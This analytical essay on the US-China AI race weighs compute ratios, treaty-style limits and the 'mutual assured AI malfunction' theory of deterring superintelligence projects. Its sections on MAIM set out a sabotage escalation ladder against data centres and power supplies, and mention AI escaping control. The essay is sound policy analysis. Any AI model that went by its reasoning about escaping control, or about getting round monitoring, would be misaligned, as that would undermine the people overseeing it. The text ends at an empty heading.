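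Heim objects to judging the rivalry by comparing each country's best model. He expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025. They didn't according to Epoch AI's index, but his argument doesn't depend on that forecast. American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a country with far fewer chips can still train a good one. But it can't run as many copies, so Heim thinks the United States could field far more "AI workers" even if both countries had equally good models.

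Whether to measure a lead in months or chips depends on the danger. If a single capable model is enough to find a flaw in a power company's software, a rival seven months behind will have the same ability in seven months, however few chips it owns. The ratio of compute is the better measure for slower and larger efforts such as weapons research, where the number of copies of the model matters.

### Twelve months is not a fixed distance

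The same lead in months is also a larger lead in capability when progress is faster. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every D months, the models of a country that leads by L months can complete tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as its rival's can. METR's older trend had a doubling time of about seven months, and recent estimates are closer to four.

| Lead | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
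|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 24 months | 10.8 times | 64 times |

At the faster pace, a follower that had cut its lag from 12 months to just under seven would be no closer in relative terms, because the leader's models would still complete tasks 3.3 times as long. A government that measured the lead only in months would think its rival was catching up. Models that complete tasks eight times as long do not make a country eight times as strong, but an agreement that fixed the lead at 12 months would become less and less favorable to the follower as progress accelerated.

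The number of months a developer is behind also differs from the time it needs to catch up. Epoch AI's figure measures how long ago an American model had the same score as the Chinese one. If a Chinese developer were a year behind and advanced at half the American pace, it would need two years to reach today's American level.

### What a lead would be enough for

Before 2022, American policy came closer to setting a limit on the lead it sought. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies such as advanced chips. He said this was no longer enough and the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Strict controls on chip exports followed in October. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* calls the older policy a sliding scale, and describes the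 Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China as an attempt to return to it.

A planner could tell when a country was two generations ahead, but the goal of as large a lead as possible can never be met, because any lead could be larger. The difference between the two goals resembles that between McNamara's assured destruction, which had a numerical target, and damage limitation, which had none. The open-ended goal has outlasted the Biden administration. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes the current aim as "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

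Anthropic argues in a May 2026 paper that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped chip smuggling, restricted Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres and prevented distillation. In the scenario it hopes for, China would not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies would use the time to write the rules for AI and strengthen their cyber defences. In the other scenario, China is only a few months behind and makes up for its weaker models by adopting them faster across its economy and armed forces. Anthropic also fears that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without enough testing. The company competes with Chinese developers and would profit from the controls it recommends.

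The ratio of compute gives a rough check on whether this lead is achievable. Anthropic cites a study which found that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. By the formula above, that ratio would give a lead of about 11 months, just short of Anthropic's range, even if China gained nothing from copying. A 24-month lead would require a ratio of nearly 170. That looks very ambitious, although the formula may underestimate the lead at such high ratios, particularly if better models start to speed up AI research, as Anthropic expects.

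Anthropic chose 12 to 24 months because it thinks such a lead is achievable and would be very useful, but that doesn't show it would be enough. Someone could probably make that stronger case for cyber defence. If the United States has a model that finds software flaws before China does, it needs enough time to find the flaws in its own systems, repair them and install the repairs. Anthropic reports that with its Mythos Preview model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A lead of a few months may be plenty for a browser that updates itself, but even 24 months may be too short for the software in power stations, where repairs take far longer to arrive. Each new model may also find flaws that the last one missed, so the United States would need the same head start again.

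Anthropic expects a continuing contest for advantage and rejects the idea of a race with a finish line. In its preferred scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028. The 12-to-24-month range is therefore better understood as a milestone than as a standard for how large a lead is enough.

### When a lead becomes permanent

A lead could be enough in another sense if it became so large that the rival could never close it. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models how this might happen. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a gap between a leader and a follower that keeps widening and that the follower is less and less able to contest.

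The model has two blocs, each with a level of AI capability, a level of economic use and a stock of computing hardware. Three mechanisms can make an early lead compound:

- In an intelligence explosion, better AI speeds up the development of still better AI.
- In a development flywheel, wide use of AI produces data that improves the models, which leads to wider use.
- With a hardware moat, the leader spends its extra income on chips, which earn it more income.

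The spread of technology to the follower and the difficulty of shifting large amounts of capital quickly work against these factors. *Decisive Economic Advantage* simulates 4,000 combinations of assumptions and counts an advantage as decisive if the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's while the gap is still growing. According to the author's summary, 40 to 60 percent of the simulations reached that point, depending on how long the initial lead lasted and how freely capital could move.

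Self-reinforcing progress at the frontier played a part in 96 percent of those cases. Another 82 simulations, about 2 percent of the total, reached the same outcome without it, nearly all through the hardware moat. The median time was about ten years with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one. A few cases with an intelligence explosion took only three years.

The 40 to 60 percent is a share of the assumptions tested, not a probability. The outcomes are also extreme. For one of two equal economies to become 100 times as large as the other in ten years, its income would have to grow about 58 percent a year faster, far beyond anything in the history of large economies. The author warns that the model leaves out allies and other countries, is not a calibrated forecast, and measures income rather than military power. A poor country with a second-strike force could still deter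 a rich one.

The more useful result is that when a follower responded to the gap in income, weak measures taken early worked better than strong ones taken late. A follower that waited for proof that the lead was permanent would usually have waited too long. One policy the author tested slowed the leader's research and restricted its ability to expand. Adopted at a fivefold gap in income, it prevented a decisive advantage in more than 90 percent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of those with one.

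It is hard to name a safe size for a lead because an early advantage may fade if technology spreads quickly or compound if the feedback is strong, and neither government can be sure in advance which will happen. The leader has reason to worry that a 12-month lead is too short, while the follower has reason to resist even a much shorter one.

### Chinese arguments for keeping pace

Some Chinese writers set a more modest goal than leadership. Huang Ping, a public policy scholar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, wrote in September 2025 that the United States clearly aims to win, but that for China "not losing" would effectively be a win. As translated in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, he advises China to keep up with each generation of American technology without trying to match or overtake the United States in every field. He thinks China is better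 at improving and selling technology than at inventing it, so he would spend less on basic research and more on getting AI used. The translators sum up his aim as "approximate parity".

Huang's goal allows for an American lead, as long as both countries stay within the same technological generation. He doesn't say how many months that is, and he is one academic with no evident authority to speak for the government. He is also describing how to compete, and someone who accepts being slightly behind in an open contest, with a chance of doing better later, may not accept a treaty that makes that position permanent.

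Reactions to American calls for a slowdown in September 2026 suggest as much. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted to combine slower development with tighter export controls that would keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible", according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told the state-run Global Times that those who are ahead but finding it harder to stay there want everyone else to slow down. The Brussels Times column adds that China is expanding its electricity supply much faster than the United States, so a limit now would constrain China just as that advantage began to matter.

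Nuclear history may not reassure Beijing either. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), the columnist recalls telling a Chinese counterpart that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

### Ratio limits

Governments have agreed to unequal limits by treaty before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and battlecruisers of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of these ships, and Japan 315,000. France and Italy accepted lower limits.

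Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American total instead of 60, because its naval planners thought a fleet that size could defeat an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific. It accepted the lower figure partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. The American navy also had to cover two oceans, and the British navy had to protect a worldwide empire, so Japan could be weaker overall and still feel reasonably safe near home. But the treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers, so the powers competed in those, and resentment of the ratio grew in the Japanese navy. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits ended two years later.

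A similar rule for AI could limit each country's total compute to a share of the other's. The United States has already applied something like this to one product, Nvidia's H200 chip. Under rules it adopted in January 2026, sales of the chip to China may not exceed 50 percent of sales in the United States (Esposito and Sergi 2026, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*). AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes going further, with the United States seeking a "fixed, favorable compute advantage" rather than the largest possible one by tying the quality of exported chips to that of the chips China makes itself. However, both are American policies that Washington could change at will, and neither restricts American purchases.

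A ratio has some advantages over a fixed limit on training compute. Both sides can buy better chips as technology improves, and new methods that spread to both countries don't upset the balance. Small hidden sites also matter less. A secret facility with 1,000 chips could defeat the MIRI draft's limit but would barely change the total of a country with a million.

The parties would still have to agree on what to count. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that Chinese companies get two-fifths of the country's AI compute by renting chips in foreign data centres. If the ratio is 10 to 1 with those chips counted as Chinese, it is almost 17 to 1 without them. Each government would prefer the method that made its own total look smaller.

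Choosing the ratio would be harder still. By the formula above, a five-to-three ratio in compute gives a lead of less than two and a half months, so the United States would have to give up most of its present advantage. If the ratio were frozen at 16 to 1, China would have to accept far worse terms than Japan did. Distance made the naval ratio tolerable, because a fleet that crosses an ocean arrives weaker and far from its bases, but a cyberattack does not lose strength with distance.

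### Goldstein and Salib's proposal

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not agree to slow AI development on terms that leave it permanently in second place. It concludes that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

A threat of this kind works by changing what China can expect without an agreement. A deal that freezes the American lead would keep China from first place if its leaders are right that they will catch up within a few years, but a deal on equal terms looks better to them if they believe the United States can hold them back further. The United States has some means of pressure because Chinese companies depend heavily on foreign chips. In November 2026 it issued a rule to limit the chips they can rent abroad and to close routes through which they got chips from manufacturers such as TSMC.

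But China can retaliate. In 2025 it answered American tariffs so effectively that President Trump backed down, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* points out that China has reduced its dependence on the American market and shown that it will withhold critical minerals and magnets. American pressure also encourages China to make its own chips. Rhodium Group thinks the 2022 controls greatly accelerated that effort, while Anthropic sees little sign that it will soon endanger the American advantage. If Anthropic is right, the American threat could remain effective for some years.

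A rival may sign a deal and not keep it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* rates the Chinese government's willingness to make and keep serious commitments on AI safety as low. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, answers such doubts by arguing that a deal needs mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. That is fair, but a country that signed only under pressure would lose its interest in the deal once the pressure eased.

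A threat is useful in bargaining only if the other side can avoid the penalty by agreeing. American policy makes this difficult, because if the United States intends to keep its lead as large as possible, Chinese leaders will expect the restrictions to continue whether or not they sign. To make the bargain work, the United States would have to promise to relax some restrictions and accept that its lead might shrink.

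A ChinaTalk article questions whether the United States needs a deal at all. Chinese companies gain a lot from following American ones, and they would lose some of that help if the Americans slowed down. Restricting American companies' compute or methods would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. If the companies instead released their models six months later, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. The argument is plausible for a modest slowdown. During a long one, Chinese companies would have less and less to copy, and their progress would then depend on China's own research and chips.

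### Can both sides have enough?

Two countries can't both be ahead on the same measure, so a lead fails the fifth test whenever each side insists on having one. Both could be satisfied only if the smallest lead the United States would accept were no larger than the longest lag China would tolerate. Huang's position suggests that this is possible. If the United States were content with a six-month lead, and China considered itself in the same generation when six months behind, neither would need to change anything.

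The stated American goals don't leave that room. "As large as possible" sets no minimum that China could agree to. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, a lead of 12 to 24 months would mean American models could complete tasks 8 to 64 times as long as Chinese models could, and it would be hard to describe the two as the same generation. A change in the pace of progress could also eliminate an overlap, even if neither government changed its mind. If China could tolerate American models that complete tasks twice as long as its own models can, it could accept a lag of seven months at the older pace but only four at the newer one. An agreement on months would need revising whenever the pace changed, and the follower would have to trust the leader to give up part of its lead each time progress sped up.

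## Sabotage as a deterrent

A country that is behind in AI may not need to catch up if it can stop the leader from turning its advantage into domination. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI) proposed a theory of deterrence based on this possibility. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state that bids for AI dominance must expect rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Deterrence therefore depends on each side's ability to disrupt the other's project much more than on the quality of its own models.

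### Why a state would resort to sabotage

The authors imagine a rival that is close to superintelligence (AI that far outperforms human experts at nearly everything), probably through automated AI research. The rival could gain a strategic monopoly if it keeps control of its AI, or endanger everyone, including its own allies, if it loses control. Either outcome threatens other states' survival, so the authors expect those states to disable the project without waiting to see which occurs.

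Promises of peaceful use would not help much, because no one could enforce them once the rival was dominant. In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said that advanced AI might find nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or help design an effective missile defence. Either capability would weaken a nuclear power's second-strike force, which protects it from being conquered or coerced.

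*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate over MAIM, includes the counterargument that even superintelligence would struggle to neutralize a nuclear deterrent. A government can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attack on its arsenal might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. That may well be right, but even a modest chance of losing its deterrent would probably alarm a government enough to make it act.

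Hendrycks does not think every dangerous ability would provoke sabotage. A model with expert knowledge of viruses, for example, is dangerous mainly in the hands of terrorists, so he expects the great powers to cooperate to keep such models away from them.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible responses as a ladder. A state would begin with espionage, to learn what the rival is building and where. It could then secretly disrupt training or make equipment fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then physical attacks on the same targets. The last step is wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI. The authors think physical attacks are probably unnecessary.

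The lower steps are less likely to start a war, partly because the victim may not know it was attacked, since training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons. The higher steps are more certain to do damage, but the victim would know about the attack and might retaliate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had already proposed threatening data centres in 2023. MIRI recounts that he called in TIME magazine for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to bomb a non-member's data centre. Yudkowsky wanted force to back up an agreement, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors think deterrence can work before any agreement exists, as long as the rivals understand how vulnerable their projects are.

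### Is MAIM already the default?

The authors go further and call MAIM the default regime, arguing that sabotaging a large AI project is easier than protecting one. Hendrycks and Khoja list the weaknesses: laboratories with lax security, hardware worth billions of dollars in buildings that are hard to hide, and a chip supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years.

These are reasons to think states could sabotage one another's projects, but they don't show that governments have decided to do so or that the threat is deterring anyone. The summary *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* claims only that the world is "already approaching" a dynamic like mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks was more cautious in the interview with Frazier and colleagues, where he said he was describing where the world might be later, not how Chinese officials were thinking at the time.

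Delaney has tried to put a probability on the prediction, taking China as the state that feels threatened:

| Step in the argument | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| If so, China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down and does not risk a world war | 60% |
| All three | about 25% |

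The figures are one researcher's judgements, and multiplying them treats the steps as more independent than they are. As Delaney points out, China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to hit back hard. The table still shows that MAIM depends on political decisions in both countries as well as on data centres being vulnerable.

Events up to autumn 2026 look more like a race than a standoff. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* describes the United States and China as both hurtling forward, and quotes President Trump's view that "Whoever wins AI wins." Supporters of MAIM could reasonably answer that nobody has yet started the fully automated research that is supposed to trigger sabotage, but this also means that the deterrent remains untested.

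### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two countries can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Both ideas rely on each side being unable to protect something it values, but they differ in what that is and when the other side would attack it.

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What each side wants to prevent | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance |
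| What it threatens to do | Destroy the attacker's society | Disable the project |
| When it would act | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What has to stay vulnerable | Cities and industry | AI projects |

Missile defences can endanger peace if peace depends on both sides being vulnerable. At a 1967 meeting in Glassboro, New Jersey, McNamara told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that such defences could provoke an arms race, or even a first strike against the country building them. Kosygin rejected the argument, according to Wikipedia's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*. Yet five years later the two countries accepted a treaty that banned defences covering their national territory and allowed each only two missile defence sites, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

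Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang apply the same reasoning to data centres. If the United States began to move its largest AI project into a bunker, China would see that it was losing its chance to stop the project and might attack during construction. They warn that even rumours of such a plan could cause alarm, and suggest that governments formally agree not to fortify their projects.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could be left with only missile strikes to threaten, which would be dangerously unstable. Hardening a project might therefore remove rivals' milder options without removing the threat of attack.

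A ban on hardening would be difficult to write, though. Missile interceptors are easier to limit because they have one purpose and inspectors can count launchers, whereas a data centre's security also keeps out criminals and terrorists. The same paper recommends that governments guard powerful models against theft by such groups. Under a ban, data centres would need security good enough to stop a terrorist organisation but not a superpower, and a software update that improved one kind of protection would often improve the other.

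Hendrycks accepts the consequence, and told Frazier that security strong enough to keep out a superpower would take many years to build and would make companies less competitive and the situation less stable. Delaney similarly suggests that people who favour MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, while people who want the United States to race ahead should strengthen its data centres early. A government that has not chosen between these strategies would struggle to decide how secure its laboratories should be.

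The missile treaty also shows that governments can change their minds about staying vulnerable. According to Atomic Archive, the United States withdrew in June 2002, after giving six months' notice, and a few days later broke ground in Alaska on a missile defence site that the treaty would have prohibited. Six months might be enough time to respond to a new missile defence, but in AI it could be most of the time that the leader's rivals have to respond.

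### Why not bury the data centres?

MAIM would not last long if a state could put its project out of reach. The authors observe that no one can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and they expect an underground one to take three to five times as long to build, adding several years. It could cost several hundred billion dollars in total, some of which would otherwise have gone to chips. Engineers would also have to remove the heat from the world's largest supercomputer. If the project later needed ten times as many chips, enlarging the site would be prohibitively difficult.

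Even a deep bunker would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff, and a rival could sabotage it during construction or threaten targets unrelated to AI. The delay is probably the strongest argument against building one, since a country that spent several extra years on construction could lose the lead it was trying to protect. The expense is a weaker argument. The four largest American technology companies planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investment in 2026 alone, so a government that expected to dominate the world might consider a few hundred billion dollars affordable.

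### Measures to keep the standoff stable

To manage the standoff, the authors recommend that each side make the steps of the ladder, and its willingness to climb them, known in advance. Otherwise a government might mistake a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a war. They also want states to develop better cyberattacks against AI projects, so that leaders who feel they have to act have a less drastic option than missiles.

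Another measure is to build large data centres far from cities, as governments did with many missile silos. Hendrycks adds that attacking a power station would be more provocative if it also supplied a city. Remote sites would save lives in an attack, but they would also make the decision to attack easier. For MAIM this is partly an advantage, because a threat is more credible if carrying it out would not kill thousands of people.

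Inspections would help states tell a dangerous project from a data center that runs chatbots for the public. The authors point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another fly unarmed aircraft over their territory to show that they weren't hiding military preparations. They think the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to admit inspectors, since refusing would risk an attack based on a mistaken suspicion. Stopping AI chip smuggling would also matter, because deterrence is less reliable against an extremist group or a reckless regime.

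Finally, the paper mentions a joint off-switch, which would let states halt a project without attacking it. This would be a cooperative counterpart to sabotage, much as inspection is to espionage. Its value would depend on who could use it. If both governments had to agree, the switch couldn't stop one that had decided to race, but if either could use it alone, each could veto the other's AI development.

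Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence by sabotage to last for some years at most, while states work out a more verifiable arrangement. They argue that rivals are unlikely to accept limits without some way to stop cheating, and that the threat of sabotage could deter it until inspections were good enough.

### Sabotage as a sufficiency criterion

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't say how much AI is enough, but their argument suggests that a state has enough if it can reliably stop any rival's project that threatens to dominate it or escape control, regardless of what its own models can do. This standard sets a minimum for a state's ability to sabotage. It also requires a trigger for sabotage, for which the authors propose automated AI research, and something like a limit on how well states protect their projects.

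This criterion is attractive because both sides can meet it at once. The United States and China could each be able to stop the other's project, and neither ability would cancel the other. A country a year behind in AI could still have enough to meet it. That would be much better for China than agreeing to remain in second place, and the United States could keep its lead in ordinary commercial AI.

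However, both governments would have to apply the rule to themselves. MIRI reads MAIM as requiring a country to limit its own AI development as well as forcing its rivals to limit theirs. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. But Delaney also thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on itself in return.

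The criterion would also apply to more than two countries, but the results are less comforting. The authors say a state can expect to lose its project if any rival considers the risk unacceptable. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason to attack than China does, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. If several countries had enough by this standard, each could stop the others, and the most fearful of them would in effect decide how far AI could advance.

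More sabotage capability also stops mattering beyond some level, because a project only has to be stopped once. Suppose a state has several methods, each with an independent 70 percent chance of stopping the project. Three methods would give it a 97 percent chance of success, and a fourth would add only two percentage points. In practice the methods would not be independent, because better security could defeat several at once, so the chance of success might level off well below 100 percent.

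The criterion tracks security well against the danger it addresses, because it concerns the ability to prevent that danger directly. It does not cover anything else a state might want from AI, such as better drones or protection against ordinary cyberattacks. Hendrycks expects countries to keep competing in drones, chips and robotics, so a state that has enough AI by this standard could still lose a conventional war to a rival with better weapons.

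The other two tests are harder to pass. A government can tell that its data centre is within range of a rival's missiles, but not whether the rival's hackers can get in. The rival can't prove that they can without giving the defenders a chance to shut them out. Better technology would not loosen this criterion as it does a limit on compute, because a more efficient project is no safer from sabotage if it still needs a large data centre. But the criterion could fail if smaller or better-protected projects became sufficient, or if hacking depended so heavily on AI that a country with weaker models could no longer break in.

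### Denial and punishment

Strategists distinguish two ways to deter an opponent. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) explains that deterrence by punishment means threatening harm far greater than anything the aggressor could gain, while deterrence by denial means threatening to make the attack fail. A Royal Australian Navy (2025) paper traces the idea of denial to 1960 work by the American scholar Glenn Snyder.

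Assured destruction was deterrence by punishment. McNamara's 400 delivered warheads would have made the Soviet Union regret launching its missiles, but would not have stopped any of them. MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, because the state that races for dominance is supposed to end up without the AI it wanted. The threats against other targets at the top of the escalation ladder are punishment, but "Superintelligence Strategy" treats them as a last resort.

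The difference can be put into a simple inequality. Let G be what a state would gain from a successful project, p the chance that the project survives sabotage, C the cost of trying, and F any further punishment the state expects. If it weighs only these things, it will go ahead when

p × G > C + F

Punishment raises F, and denial lowers p. If the gain is worth five times the cost and there is no further punishment, sabotage has to succeed more than 80 percent of the time to deter the attempt. If the gain is worth 50 times the cost, sabotage has to succeed more than 98 percent of the time, which in the earlier example would take four methods rather than three. MAIM's own premise makes deterrence harder, because a state that believes superintelligence would let it rule the world will assign G a very high value.

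In a related objection that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, RAND researchers led by Iskander Rehman argued that stopping voluntarily has "essentially the same costs" as suffering an attack. The state loses its AI programme either way, so it might as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. McNamara's threat did not have this weakness, because the Soviet government could keep its cities by holding back.

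Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence. If rivals reserve their harshest threats for the riskiest methods, the state has a reason to choose safer ones. The state will also have to spend money and time protecting its project, and its refusal to negotiate will reveal its intentions. Most of these benefits come from obstructing the state rather than persuading it to stop.

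Denial does have an important advantage, because it can still work after deterrence has failed. If the Soviet Union had attacked despite McNamara's threat, retaliation would have killed millions without saving the Americans already dead. By contrast, a state that disables a rival's project after the rival ignores its threat of sabotage has still prevented what it feared, provided the attack doesn't start a war.

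Denial also makes it less important for the victim to know who attacked. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had earlier criticized MAIM for lacking the reliable retaliation and clear attribution that support nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the risk of sabotage can deter a state whether or not anyone can trace the attack. They are right about denial, since the victim loses its project whoever was responsible, but they also want early sabotage to warn the rival that it is approaching a red line. Sabotage that looks like a software fault cannot give that warning, so the attacker would have to choose between hiding its attack and warning its rival.

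MAIM relies on denial, so in one respect it is closer to counterforce, the targeting of enemy weapons, than to assured destruction. The number of warheads McNamara needed depended mainly on the number of Soviet cities, which was small. Under MAIM, how much sabotage a state needs depends on how many places its rival could use to finish a project, and each new data centre may add one.

Sabotage also leaves much less room for delay than nuclear retaliation. A second-strike force is built to survive an attack, so a president could wait until there was no doubt about what had happened. A state that relied on sabotage would have to act on incomplete evidence before the rival finished its project, because the finished project might give the rival the means to prevent any response.

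## Whether rivals could detect a project in time and delay it long enough

Deterrence by sabotage depends on two quantities that a government could try to estimate. The first is warning time, which is how long a project still has to run when a rival recognises it as dangerous. The second is delay, which is how much later the project finishes because of the rival's attacks.

### The arithmetic of delay

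Suppose a project needs 12 months of undisturbed work and a rival recognises it on the first day. The rival attacks every two months, half of the attacks succeed, and each success sets the project back three months. On average, the project loses a month and a half of work every two months, so it advances at a quarter of its normal speed and takes about 48 months.

More generally, if a share s of attacks succeed, each success costs d months, and attacks come T months apart, the expected delay per calendar month is

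r = s × d ÷ T

and a project with W months of work left takes W ÷ (1 − r) months. When r reaches 1, the expected delay keeps pace with the calendar and the project stops advancing.

| Months between attacks | Success rate | Months lost per success | r | Time for a 12-month project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 0.25 | 16 months |
| 4 | 50% | 3 | 0.375 | 19 months |
| 2 | 25% | 3 | 0.375 | 19 months |
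| 2 | 50% | 3 | 0.75 | 48 months |
| 2 | 60% | 3 | 0.9 | 120 months |
| 2 | 50% | 4 | 1 | No expected end |

Small changes in the inputs make a large difference close to the halting point. Raising the success rate from 50 to 60 percent turns a four-year project into a ten-year one. A planner who was unsure whether a successful attack would delay the rival by one month or three could not say whether the project would finish four months late or three years late. The outcome also depends on luck. Even in the last row, there is a 1 in 32 chance that all five attacks due before the end of the year fail and the project finishes on time.

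The formula also overstates what the attacker can achieve, because it assumes that an attack causes its full delay even if the project is still recovering from the last one. A missile that hits a data centre already in ruins achieves little. If the rival can do damage only while the project is running, and attacks once for every two months of work, three of its six attacks succeed and the project takes 21 months. No success rate would then stop the project completely, unless the rival also kept hitting the repairs or the replacement site.

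Late warning makes it harder to delay a project long enough. In the main example, each month of warning allows three months of delay, so a rival that recognises the project with three months to go delays it by nine months, compared with 36 months if it has a year's warning. Delaney's estimate of MAIM's chances counts a delay of six months as success, a much lower standard than a complete halt. For a six-month delay, r would have to be only a third with a year's warning, but two-thirds with three months' warning.

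The value of a six-month delay depends on the saboteur's own AI program. A country seven months behind, roughly the average Chinese lag on Epoch AI's index, could nearly catch up if its own work continued at the usual pace. A country with no competitive AI project could use the time only to negotiate or prepare.

### What a rival could see

Large AI sites are hard to hide. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a cluster of data centres under construction in Abu Dhabi, with a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location was not publicly known, but two people familiar with the project confirmed the location to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Iran is far from the frontier of AI, so a state evidently does not need advanced AI to find a site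 of this size.

Satellite images can't show what a data centre's chips are computing. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM's proponents rely too much on chips, compute and data centres to judge progress. New algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data could matter just as much and are much harder to see. His example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after training it for considerably less than American frontier models cost. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. The episode shows that a rival can miss an important improvement in method, but it is weak evidence that a country could secretly leap ahead, because the surprise was mainly about cost.

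Arnold worries about mistakes in both directions. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence, and prompt an unnecessary attack. Or they might overlook a powerful new model design and respond too late. False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose one large project in 20 is dangerous, and analysts classify both kinds correctly 90 percent of the time. Among 100 projects, they would correctly flag four or five as dangerous and wrongly flag nine or ten, so about two in three alarms would be false.

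Spies can learn things that satellites can't, but probably not equally well in the United States and China. Delaney expects American security to be too weak to stop China from following technical work inside American projects. Arnold also thinks Western laboratories are easier to penetrate, because close ties to the state and fewer legal restraints on counterintelligence protect Chinese ones better. American analysts can study the models that Chinese companies publish, but those companies could stop publishing them. China might therefore get more warning of an American project than the United States would get of a Chinese one, which would make mutual assured AI malfunction less mutual.

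Even accurate intelligence about a rival's project has to persuade the leaders who would decide whether to attack it. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence, and that predicting a new technology's effects is much harder than spying on its development. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence and cyber agencies spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology even when the stakes are low, and that Chinese analysts are presumably as alert as American ones. This answer is convincing about the spying but less so about the decision to attack, because political leaders might not believe their analysts. Delaney's 70 percent probability that China would expect to lose almost all its power also assumes that Chinese awareness will grow a great deal in the coming years.

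Speed is the other difficulty. Arnold mentions a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which AI advances to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days, far too fast for espionage, deliberation and sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the advance to take months to years. Delaney points out that MAIM makes most sense if AI advances at a moderate pace, because a very fast advance would blindside China, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive advantage.

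Even if a project took months, rivals might not have enough time to detect and disrupt it. METR spent 11 weeks on its Anthropic assessment. If a spy agency needed as long to recognise automated research, it would have more than nine months left to disrupt a 12-month project but only about two weeks to disrupt a three-month one.

Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a policy of well-timed sabotage, unlike a race, can't go ahead without good intelligence about rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threat of attack will persuade states to admit inspectors. In MIRI's essay on MAIM, David Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

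A state could avoid this circular problem by demanding access to every site above a certain size, which satellites can show, and treating a refusal as the trigger for action. Abecassis wants something close to this, but with the line drawn much earlier, at advanced chip manufacturing or large concentrations of computing power. Rivals would get far more warning, but they would have to treat many ordinary data centres as potential threats.

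### How quickly a project recovers

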